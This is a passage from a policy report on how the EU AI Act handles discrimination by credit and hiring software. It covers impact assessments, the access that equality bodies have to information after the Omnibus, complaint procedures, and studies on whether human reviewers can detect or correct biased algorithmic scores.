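The last row is the Act's only direct reference to a deployer's own complaint procedure. The bank must describe its arrangements, but the Act sets no standard for them, so a statement that customers may write to its service centre might be enough. The bank must send the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the AI Office is to develop. Shrishak and Pénicaud warn that a questionnaire could turn the exercise into box-ticking and may not show which grounds of discrimination the bank tested for or how it defined the groups.

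The applicant will probably never see the assessment. Public authorities must put a summary in an EU database, which is open to the public except for areas such as policing and migration, but private banks don't have to register their use of a system. Member states could change this if *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* is right that Article 27 sets only a minimum. The article makes that argument for public-sector deployers, which are easier for governments to instruct than banks are.

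The Digital Omnibus made the assessment easier to complete. Where a data protection impact assessment already meets one of the obligations, the deployer may now refer to it or copy the relevant part. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of the digital rights network and eight other organisations, welcomes the decision to keep the assessment but fears that companies will use the cross-reference as a shortcut. EDRi says that data protection assessments tend in practice to focus on data security. The bank may refer only to analysis that exists, so an assessment about encryption and passwords would not cover parental leave. But the authority will notice the gap only if someone there reads the data protection assessment.

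### Equality bodies after the Omnibus

Article 77 lets the national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, obtain records that the applicant cannot demand herself. An equality body has this power only if its government has put it on a public list. Governments had to publish these lists by 2 November 2024 and must keep them up to date. The Omnibus then changed how a listed body gets its information, as the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows.

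| | Before the Omnibus | Since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Route | The body could request documents under the Act and only had to inform the market surveillance authority | The body asks the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary |
| Material | Documentation | Information and documentation, in machine-readable form |
| Systems | High-risk systems in Annex III | No express limit |
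| Speed | Not specified | Without undue delay |
| Cooperation | Not specified | A mutual duty to assist each other |

If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken equality law, the body can still make a reasoned request for technical testing of a high-risk system. The market surveillance authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. In the applicant's case, testers could feed the software pairs of files that are identical except that one includes 14 months of reduced income. They could also check how many women and men lose points for such a period.

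EDRi objects that the new route makes rights bodies depend on another authority, which adds friction and delay, especially where they monitor police or migration systems. The legislators respond in recital 36 of the official text on EUR-Lex that these bodies keep any power they already have under other laws to demand information directly from a company. The effect of the change therefore depends on the country. An equality body with strong investigative powers of its own loses little and gains the help of an authority that is obliged to assist it. A body without such powers could previously demand the documents directly, but now has to wait for a financial supervisor that may have other priorities.

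While the Omnibus was still a proposal, Ireland's human rights and equality commission (IHREC) was already worried about access. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*, it sought revisions to an EU interpretative note on these bodies, which it said would ensure that they could promptly obtain, understand and use the documentation. A small office without a statistician may find understanding the documentation harder than obtaining or using it.

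### What the Council of Europe guidelines advise

Shrishak and Pénicaud wrote their guidelines for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, together with the equality bodies of Belgium, Finland and Portugal. The guidelines focus on the public sector. They date from December 2025, so they describe the old version of Article 77. Most of the advice still works if equality bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority.

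They first explain how a body can find cases without waiting for victims to come forward. It should map the high-risk systems in the EU database, read the published summaries of impact assessments, and request the full results where a summary looks doubtful. It would then decide whether to investigate how the system behaves in use, which an assessment made before first use cannot show. When it receives a vendor's bias tests, it should check how the vendor defined the groups. They give the example of a system that performs well for Black people overall but poorly for Black women, who then lose their welfare benefits.

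The guidelines also advise equality bodies to settle practical questions before the first dispute, such as who will carry out a test, what it will cover and how long a "reasonable time" is. The bodies should agree on triggers that oblige the market surveillance authority to notify them whenever discrimination may be involved. Shrishak and Pénicaud prefer false alarms to missed cases, because supervisors of banks or products may not recognise discrimination. This is sensible as long as the equality body has enough staff to check the notifications.

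They cite France as an example of shared expertise. A team of about 20 data scientists at its economy ministry is available to all central agencies and regulators, including the equality body. The head of the equality body also sits on the board of the data protection authority and so hears about every case it receives. Countries without such links would first need a law that allows rights bodies to share information.

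Finally, equality bodies should have a clear complaint procedure of their own, train staff to recognise when someone has a right to an explanation, and tell people that using that right does not replace legal action. An adviser who had read the guidelines would tell the loan applicant to ask the bank for its reasons now and bring the reply to the next meeting.

### A complaint procedure that could work

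Most people will complain to the bank first, and the AI Act leaves the design of the complaints procedure almost entirely to the bank. The procedure below would meet most of BEUC's requests. Its time limits are illustrative, since the Act contains none.

| Stage | What the bank does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Says that software will help decide, and how to complain | Before scoring, and again in the rejection letter |
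| Reasons | States the score, the threshold, the main factors and what the loan officer did | With the rejection letter |
| Correction | Accepts corrections and new information from the applicant | 30 days for her to respond |
| Fresh review | Has a second officer decide without seeing the score or the first decision | 10 working days |
| Answer | Gives the new decision with reasons, and names the supervisor and the equality body | 2 working days |
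| Feedback | Records the disputed factor and the outcome for the analyst who monitors the software | Monthly |

The applicant would learn about the 40 points on the day of her rejection. She could reply that she has been back at work for a year on her old salary, and attach three payslips. A second officer would then judge whether she can afford the repayments.

The fresh review is the stage most likely to fail. The bank has to remove the score from the file because it would anchor the second officer's judgement. The officer would still know that the customer had been rejected, since people complain about rejections. The bank could hide this by mixing each disputed file with two files from accepted customers who scored just above 600. If 100 people complain in six months, the officer reads 300 files, which takes about six hours a week at half an hour each. The extra files also show how strict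 the officer is. If she would reject half of the accepted customers, her agreement with a rejection is weak evidence that the rejection was right.

She will still see the 14 months of reduced income in the bank statements and may count them against the applicant, as the software did. The bank therefore needs a written rule on what officers should consider, for instance that they judge present income and ignore past parental leave. She also should not report to the manager responsible for the original decisions.

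Time limits spare applicants a long wait and also help preserve evidence. Providers and deployers must both keep logs for at least six months, after which the logs may be deleted. An applicant who first hears from the bank after seven months may therefore find that nobody can reconstruct her score. A bank that takes complaints seriously would keep the log of every disputed decision until the dispute is over.

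In the last stage, the analyst uses the individual complaints to check the software. Suppose that 40 of the 100 complaints concern the deduction for reduced income, and that the second officer reverses 18 of these and 6 of the other 60. The difference between reversal rates of 45% and 10% gives the analyst a reason to examine the deduction, though it does not prove that the software disadvantages women. The analyst rescores all 4,000 applications that the bank rejected in those six months without the deduction, and finds that 250 people would have reached 600, 200 of them women.

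The bank may argue that a drop in income predicts missed payments, but it would need evidence. If it has none, it should remove the deduction and reopen all 250 cases. Even if all 18 successful complainants came from these cases, complaints alone would have helped in about one in 14 of them.

Complaint figures can also be misleading, because people who write confidently or know a lawyer complain more often, while people who have been refused all their lives may not bother. Analysts should investigate clusters of complaints, but they should never assume that the software is fair to a group just because its members haven't complained.

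### People who never learn that they lost out

The 232 people who got no help illustrate the main objection to this approach. Detecting discrimination requires comparing applicants, and a rejected applicant sees only her own case. The woman with the 40-point deduction at least has a suspicious factor in her letter. If the software had used dozens of small proxies, each deducting two or three points, her explanation would have looked harmless. People who never read the notice will not ask for an explanation. A complaints system could therefore work as the legislators intended while most of those affected never use it.

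Supporters reply that the affected person does not have to act alone. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce under Directive (EU) 2020/1828, the EU's law on representative actions. BEUC had called for this addition as early as 2022. Designated organisations can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice and to order redress for a group of consumers. A single applicant would be unlikely to sue over a €15,000 loan, but an organisation acting for 250 applicants can spread the cost of a statistician across all of them.

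Collective action also partly helps with the missing comparison. If a consumer group collects 60 rejection letters and 45 mention a drop in income, it knows which factor to question. It still needs the bank's data to find out how the bank treated men with the same drop, because customers who got their loans have no reason to send in letters. Under the directive, an organisation that has presented the evidence reasonably available to it can ask the court to order the bank to disclose more. It can also complain under Article 85 in its own name, without first finding a victim, or take the letters to an equality body that can request a test.

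Outsiders first need to know which systems to examine, and the Omnibus has made this harder. Vendors that exempt their software from the high-risk rules must still register it, a duty that the Commission had proposed to abolish. But according to EDRi, the public entry no longer has to include the vendor's reasons for the exemption or the countries where the system is on sale. A consumer group in Portugal could find the entry without learning whether anyone there uses the software.

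The argument for collective action is therefore strongest for consumers who deal with large companies in countries with well-funded organisations. It is weaker for the woman who applied to become a depot manager, because a job applicant is probably not a consumer under the directive and her prospective employer does not have to carry out an impact assessment. She would depend on an equality body or a trade union, and on national rules about what either may do on her behalf.

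## Can a reviewer recognise a biased output?

A recruiter could spare applicants the need to complain, but only if she recognises an unfair score when she reviews it. Article 14 rests on the assumption that she can. Sceptics argue that a single file often shows no sign of bias, and that even a batch of 20 files is too small to reveal a gap between men's and women's scores.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes the Act's approach as "at best, empirically naïve". It uses the hypothetical example of a medical system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, and raises the question of how often those doctors could tell the system's good answers from its bad ones. We cannot work this out from the two percentages alone, because a doctor who is less accurate overall may still know something the system doesn't. We have to measure how well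 people pick out the bad answers.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying whether reviewers can recognise unfair outputs with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint tone was present. For a reviewer, the signal is an unfair output. Flagging it is a hit, accepting it is a miss, and flagging a fair output is a false alarm.

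Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are unfair. She flags 70% of the unfair outputs but also 20% of the fair ones.

| | She flags it | She accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair output | 35 (hits) | 15 (misses) | 50 |
| Fair output | 190 (false alarms) | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of her 225 interventions, or about 16%, are correct, mainly because unfair outputs are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were unfair, the same two rates would produce 350 hits and 100 false alarms, and 78% of her interventions would be correct. How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after she flags an output. If the output is reversed at once, she adds 190 errors while removing 35. If the file only goes to a colleague, the company pays for 190 unnecessary checks.

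Her overall accuracy would be a poor guide to her usefulness. She judges 79.5% of the outputs correctly, while a colleague who accepts everything without reading it would score 95%. To avoid this kind of confusion, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recommends separating how well someone can tell two situations apart from how cautiously they respond.

The first of these is sensitivity, usually written d′. The second is the response threshold, or how much evidence she needs before she flags something. (Psychologists call it "response bias", but the term covers any general readiness or reluctance to flag, not only prejudice.) Sensitivity follows from the two rates:

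d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.52 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.37

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means she flags fair and unfair outputs at the same rate. If her d′ stays at 1.37 and only her threshold moves, the results change as follows.

| Threshold | Unfair outputs caught | Fair outputs flagged | Correct share of her flags |
|---|---|---|---|
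| Strict | 20 of 50 | 48 of 950 | 29% |
| As in the example | 35 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 16% |
| Lenient | 45 of 50 | 443 of 950 | 9% |

None of these thresholds makes her reliable. She would need a d′ of about 2.3 to catch 70% of the unfair outputs and be right about half of the outputs she flags.

The distinction between threshold and sensitivity helps in judging the remedies that employers and legislators favour. Requiring a 15-minute report for every override probably raises a recruiter's threshold for overriding the software, and a warning about automation bias probably lowers it. Neither gives her new evidence about the applicant. More time, a better explanation or learning about the software's known faults could improve her sensitivity, which is what she needs most.

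Langer and colleagues point out that someone also has to choose a standard of unfairness before anyone can count hits. If the standard is that career breaks should not matter, flagging the score of 54 in the earlier example is a hit. If the standard is that the company should interview the applicants most likely to do the job well, the same flag might be a false alarm. If the standard applies only to groups, there may be nothing to count, because a gap between two groups does not show which of the recruiter's decisions were right.

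### Spotting unfair decisions when the rule is known

*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity to sex discrimination in this way, apparently for the first time. The decisions came from a fictional panel of supervisors, not from an AI system. Participants first learned the panel's rule, under which every employee whose three performance scores averaged more than 3.5 got a pay rise. They practised until they correctly predicted 18 of 20 consecutive decisions. They then looked at 256 decisions on fairly close cases, each with the employee's name, portrait and scores, and flagged those that might be biased. The panel had denied a rise to half of the women who deserved one and given one to half of the men who did not.

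In the first study, the 247 participants had an average d′ of 1.66 and were slightly reluctant to flag. That corresponds to catching about 75% of the unjust decisions and flagging about 16% of the just ones. If they reviewed the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example with the same threshold, they would find about 38 of the 50 unfair ones, but four out of five of their flags would still be wrong.

A recruiter choosing a depot manager would probably do worse than the participants, because nobody has a formula for who would be good at that job. The participants knew exactly what made a rise deserved and had all three scores, so they could find the unjust decisions by arithmetic without looking at the employee's sex.

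Participants were also more willing to flag a refusal than an award, whether or not the decision was just. A recruiter with the same habit would closely check the rejections of women but overlook a mediocre man whom the software had ranked too high, even though he may have taken a place that should have gone to one of them.

Participants were also more inclined to suspect a refusal when the employee was a woman. In a second study, Jakob and colleagues showed some participants a panel that was biased against men instead. The tendency almost disappeared but did not reverse. Participants also rated, from 0 to 6, how often the panel had unfairly refused women and men. When the victims were women, the ratings were 3.5 for women and 2.3 for men. When the victims were men, they were 3.1 for men and 2.7 for women. The two biases were equally large, but participants perceived a gap about a third as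 wide when the bias ran against their expectations.

People can therefore learn a pattern from individual cases, at least if they see hundreds of them, know the rule and face a very crude bias. They learn it less well when the bias is not the one they expect.

### When the software breaks a tie

Hiring often involves choosing between people who are about equally good, so no choice is plainly a mistake. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how biased recommendations affect such choices. Its analysis covers 528 people in the United States and 1,526 hiring scenarios across 16 occupations, half high-status, such as computer systems analyst, and half low-status, such as housekeeper.

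In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates. Four of the candidates were men with similar qualifications. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The CVs signalled their race or ethnicity through names and memberships of student and community groups. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. Every remaining selection therefore had two candidates from one group and one from the other.

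Participants made their first choice without AI. They then saw three more scenarios in random order, one each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased simulated AI recommendations. The neutral recommendations included one White and one non-White candidate. The moderately biased ones copied or reversed preferences the researchers had measured in three real language models. The severely biased ones included everyone from one group and nobody from the other.

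| AI recommendations | Choices favouring White candidates, high-status jobs | Choices favouring White candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias for non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias for non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

(These are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. The differences between no advice and neutral advice could be due to chance.)

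Under moderate bias, people favoured White candidates about as often as the software did. When the bias was severe, they departed from it somewhat more, by about 10 to 15 percentage points, but still followed it most of the time. A few comparisons between moderate bias and no or neutral advice were not statistically significant, but the overall pattern is clear and holds for both directions of bias.

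Participants who called the recommendations unimportant were only partly protected from the software's bias. Their choices shifted by an average of only 4% when severe bias followed the usual stereotype, with White candidates in high-status jobs and others in low-status ones, but by 49% when equally severe bias went against it. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it fits Jakob and colleagues' findings about expectations.

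Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, White faces share a key with high-status words, and many employers use it in training on unconscious prejudice. Participants who took it first made less stereotypical choices. Their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates was about 13% higher for high-status jobs, and their preference for Asian candidates was about 13% lower for low-status jobs. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the effect of task order differed significantly by job status but none of the individual comparisons was significant. People's test scores did not predict their choices either, so any benefit may have come from thinking about stereotypes just beforehand, and an employer should not expect it to last over many reviews.

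The experiment is limited because it used a simulated AI, recruited participants online and covered only racial bias among men. The participants were American and may hold different stereotypes from European recruiters. However, personnel and banking professionals in a Joint Research Centre experiment in Italy and Germany also followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

The candidates' equal qualifications matter more for interpreting the results. Participants who followed a biased recommendation still picked qualified people, and each participant saw severe bias only once, so they had no record from which to recognise a pattern. Wilson and colleagues give strong evidence that reviewers will not neutralise bias when candidates are equally qualified. They give much less evidence about what reviewers do when the software ranks a man above a clearly better-qualified woman.

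### Explanations that inform and explanations that reassure

A vendor's explanation of an output seems to help a reviewer recognise bias only if it includes the fact that makes the output unfair.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was still right 93.7% of the time. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

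The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions. One group saw little else. A second also saw statistics on the model's accuracy, and a third saw those statistics, profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's grades. All the added information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and sex.

The third group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two. A larger share of its members' mistakes came from following the model. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or sex, and fewer did so in the other two groups. Nobody worked out the rule completely.

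The profiles of similar candidates were accurate but could still mislead participants, because they gave the candidates' real exam results rather than the model's predictions. A participant could see that a similar Black man had passed, but not that the model would have predicted he would fail. Hiring software could mislead a recruiter in the same way if it showed her its accuracy rate and a chart of the applicant's experience but left out the nine points for the career break.

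An alternative is to show reviewers the bias itself. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to decide whether to grant prisoners parole under three conditions: alone, with AI recommendations, and with both the recommendations and a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased for or against an ethnic group and which data contributed to the bias. The order of the conditions varied between participants. The study reports that decisions were most even with the chart.

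The study's gap in parole refusals between Black and White prisoners may have been smaller with the AI and the chart only because participants made more decisions with them. They made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and half of the prisoners in each set were Black and half White. For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap between the shares of Black and White prisoners refused parole, regardless of which share was higher. The average gap was 27 points for people deciding alone, 19 with the AI and 14 with the chart. Gaps that arise by chance also shrink as the number of decisions grows. With four prisoners in each group, a single decision changes the gap by 25 points, while with 16 it changes it by about six. Someone who tossed a coin for every prisoner would have average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points in the three sets.

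Daish and colleagues say a simulation they ran beforehand showed that the unequal numbers made no significant difference. That is hard to reconcile with this calculation, so the study is weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. Its other results are modest. Participants correctly identified the size of the bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Their agreement with the AI fell only from 59% to 57%, which could be chance, and they found the system harder to use. The AI and the charts were simulated, so the charts could not have helped participants tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

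Some evidence suggests that noticing bias affects how people treat an algorithm. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a hiring experiment with German and Turkish candidates, found that participants who noticed the algorithm's bias rated it as less fair. According to Wilson and colleagues, these participants also relied on it less. But they also had more negative attitudes towards algorithms in general. Seeing the bias may have made them sceptical, or they may have seen it because they were already sceptical. In the second case, telling other people about the bias might achieve less.

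Explanations can probably help the recruiter recognise a bias that has a visible cause, such as the deduction for a career break. General information about how good the software is does not help her find such a cause, and it may lead her to stop looking.

### What one file can show

A reviewer can plausibly recognise an unfair output when the evidence is in the file and she knows what a fair result would look like. To recognise most other kinds of bias, she needs information from outside the file.

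| Bias in the hiring software | What the recruiter can see in one file | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| It misreads two overlapping jobs as a career break | The mistake, if the screen shows the dates it used | The CV beside the software's input |
| It deducts nine points for a career break | The deduction, if the explanation names it | The score without the break, and how many women and men lose points |
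| It prefers men among equally good applicants | Nothing unusual | Selection rates by sex among comparable applicants |
| It uses dozens of small proxies for sex | Several harmless-looking deductions | Scores for pairs of CVs that differ only in those details, and selection rates by sex |
| It overlooks suitable women more often than suitable men | Perhaps one strong candidate with a low score | Later job performance, including that of some people the software would have rejected |

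The company can get the last kind of evidence only by hiring some low-scoring applicants, which few employers will want to do on purpose. Overrides help because when a recruiter shortlists a woman against the software's advice and the company hires her, it can see whether her low score was right.

A recruiter who knew the selection rates would have a reason to set a lower threshold for flagging a woman's rejection as unfair. She would then catch more unfair rejections but would also flag more fair ones. It is better to use the statistics to choose which files she reads. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a fairness monitor that points the reviewer to individual outputs that may be unfair, so that she can check whether they are plausible.

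Suppose such a monitor picks out 100 of the 1,000 outputs, including 40 of the 50 unfair ones. If the reviewer still catches 70% of the unfair outputs she sees and flags 20% of the fair ones, she makes 28 correct interventions and 12 wrong ones. Now 70% of her interventions are right instead of 16%, and she has 900 fewer files to read. But she finds seven fewer unfair outputs, because the monitor did not send her ten of them. In practice, her false-alarm rate would probably rise, since the fair outputs a monitor picks out are likely to be the ones that most resemble unfair ones.

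## Do reviewers' decisions reduce discrimination or add to it?

A recruiter's power to override an AI system's scores protects applicants only if she uses it well. She may leave a score in place even when she recognises that it is unfair, and she can also override scores that were fair. The largest European test of how professionals use this power comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

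### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a small loan that tripled in value and decided how much to repay. The researchers therefore knew how well every applicant had performed.

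They then trained software to predict who would be among the top 30%. The "generic" version used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

In summer 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 professionals decided without AI, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed.

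Participants who used AI saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. In one sample screen from the generic system, the man gets two pluses for his gender and the woman gets two minuses, so participants did not have to detect the bias themselves. The researchers also told participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, and that relying on the fair system would not.

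Participants nevertheless relied on both systems equally, and followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they departed from it so often that they earned no more than people who had no AI.

| Condition | Gender | Nationality |
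|---|---|---|
| No AI | Choices favoured women | Choices favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Choices favoured men | Choices favoured Germans |

The generic system reversed the gender preference even though participants often passed over the applicant it graded higher. Weak reliance is enough to produce this effect. Suppose a company fills 100 posts, choosing between one man and one woman for each, and its software always grades the man higher. If recruiters follow the software 55% of the time, the company hires 55 men and 45 women. It could also truthfully say that its recruiters overruled the software 45 times.

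Participants' own preferences affected their choices in addition to the software's effect. Before choosing, they had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. People who said they preferred a group chose its members more often, and this effect was about equally strong with the fair system, with the generic system and without AI.

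The results for the fair system do not rule out indirect discrimination. The researchers first tried a toolkit for reducing bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both inputs instead. Income stayed in the model and can act as a proxy for gender. The analysis would not reveal this, because it estimates the effect of gender among applicants with the same income, education and other characteristics. If the software had rated women lower because of their lower incomes, it could still have appeared fair.

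The effect of the warning about the generic system is also hard to judge, because every group that used that system received it. Few employers would warn recruiters so explicitly, so it is discouraging that even with the warning, participants relied on the generic system as much as on the fair one. But participants were promised money for picking good performers, and no applicant could sue them. Some may have regarded gender as a legitimate clue in a game about adding numbers, and would behave differently at work.

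Thirteen participants later volunteered for interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted better guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. These volunteers' views cannot be generalized to the whole sample, but their attitude is a problem for Article 14 of the AI Act, because a recruiter who has the power to correct a biased score may not use it if she thinks her employer is happy with the result.

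### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it confirms a stereotype or an existing belief. Unlike general overtrust in software, which may affect everyone equally, it can lead to discriminatory decisions even when the software is even-handed. Suppose hiring software wrongly gives low scores to 20 men and 20 women. The recruiter doubts that a man would be a bad depot manager, so she looks again and corrects 12 of the men's scores but only 5 of the women's. As a result, 8 men and 15 women lose their chance at the job.

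Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer more to an algorithm's predictions when these match common stereotypes. VU Amsterdam reports that they do, but the full results are more mixed. Members of the public showed this pattern, but they treated advice from a human expert in the same way. When the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, the pattern did not appear. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. If they are right, awareness of discrimination can help reviewers avoid this pattern.

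Gaudeul and colleagues also report that participants followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched their own. This can happen without selective adherence. Suppose recruiters who prefer men choose the man in 60% of pairs without advice and in 70% when software recommends him, while recruiters who prefer women choose him in 40% and 50%. The recruiters who prefer men agree with the software more often, but its advice has the same ten-point effect on both groups. Selective adherence would mean that the advice had a larger effect on the recruiters who prefer men, say fifteen points against five. Since preferences had much the same influence in all three conditions, the Joint Research Centre's data look more like the case where the effect is equal. They are good evidence that people's prejudices persist when they use AI, but weaker evidence that people selectively follow advice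 they like.

### Child welfare workers who departed from the score

The best evidence that reviewers can reduce disparities comes from American child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child will enter foster care or that someone will report the family again.

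For more than a year, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined whether staff noticed. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but to only around 30% of the others. They were often right to do so, since more than half of the families they investigated whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

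Workers also resisted scores that were too high. The tool marked the most serious cases for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They still investigated only 66% of these cases, and only 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake.

These workers could catch the errors because they had heard the call and could open the records behind the score. They had also done the job before the tool existed. But the fault was a calculation error, like hiring software misreading two overlapping jobs as a career break, and workers could find it without understanding how the tool treated different groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the tool was introduced.

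Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the county had let the same tool decide alone. They assumed that the county would then have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The table gives the corrected figures that Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated after the county sent them better data, in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

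| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The cut-off of 15 affects the comparison but does not explain the whole difference. At that cut-off, relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children in both groups than the workers investigated. Investigating only the children the tool marked for mandatory investigation would have meant far fewer investigations than the workers carried out, but the gap would still have been almost 12 points.

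The workers' own gap was almost the same before and after the tool was introduced, so the safest conclusion is that they kept the tool from widening the gap, not that working with it made them much fairer. Investigation rates alone do not show which children needed protection, so it is unclear how much of either gap was unjustified. On the outcomes the tool was built to predict, the workers were right in 50.4% of cases and the tool in 48.4%, although the tool had been ahead before the correction.

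Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 workers to find out how they narrowed the tool's gap. Many thought the tool scored families too high if they had often dealt with public services, a group that in the United States includes many poor and Black families. One caseworker saw a score of 20 for the family of a teenager who had used public mental health services more than 50 times. She wanted to close the report because the boy was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing. Others took into account that people report Black families more readily. Workers also discussed doubtful cases with each other, and a supervisor made the final decision.

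These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place in 2021, while the decisions in the table date from 2016 to 2018, when the county used an earlier version of the tool. Some supervisors also said they never considered race and that the smaller gap was a side effect of looking at the whole case.

### Newer evidence from child protection

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in another American county. For a random selection of families, teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. Children in these families later suffered less harm, as measured by an index built from hospital records. They had 21% fewer hospital admissions with injuries, although that result on its own narrowly misses conventional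 statistical significance.

In this trial, the tool seems to have reduced racial disparities in the workers' decisions. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children about 60 percentage points more often than other children. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had little more than 20 members, so the true effect could be much smaller. Earlier versions of the paper also reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities across four disadvantaged groups. Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a problem with a statistical software command, and the corrected reductions are not statistically significant.

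Grimon and Mills attribute the benefits to the score's summary of a family's history, which left the team free to concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed. Workers did not just investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills also estimate that following the score alone would have made investigations of Hispanic and low-income children more disproportionate.

Such cooperation is not automatic. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 207 case discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, where some teams saw a risk score after reaching an initial judgement. The teams accepted without question scores that matched their view. When a score differed, they usually explained why it must be wrong, for instance because it gave too much weight to old problems.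 The score changed their decision in only two cases.

Hiding a score from recruiters until they have rated the applicant themselves could therefore stop good software from correcting a recruiter's bias. If the recruiter and the software are biased in the same way, a matching score will only make her more confident in her rating.

### Recruiters who could not see names

A study from Denmark is closer to the logistics company's situation. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at the job portal Jobindex, where Kaya works, between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters there search a database of CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. They can first look at a list of 100 candidates recommended by software, or skip it. The portal hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from recruiters.

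Kaya and Bogers found that the selection-rate ratio between women and men among the people recruiters contacted was 0.81 when the recruiters skipped the recommendations and 0.85 when they looked at them first. The ratio would have been 0.70 if the portal had simply contacted the software's top candidates.

The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 is weak evidence that people and software do best together, because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy was to fill. A more reliable comparison uses only the vacancies for which they looked at the list. For these, the software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 and the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85, so the recruiters reduced the software's gender gap but did not close it.

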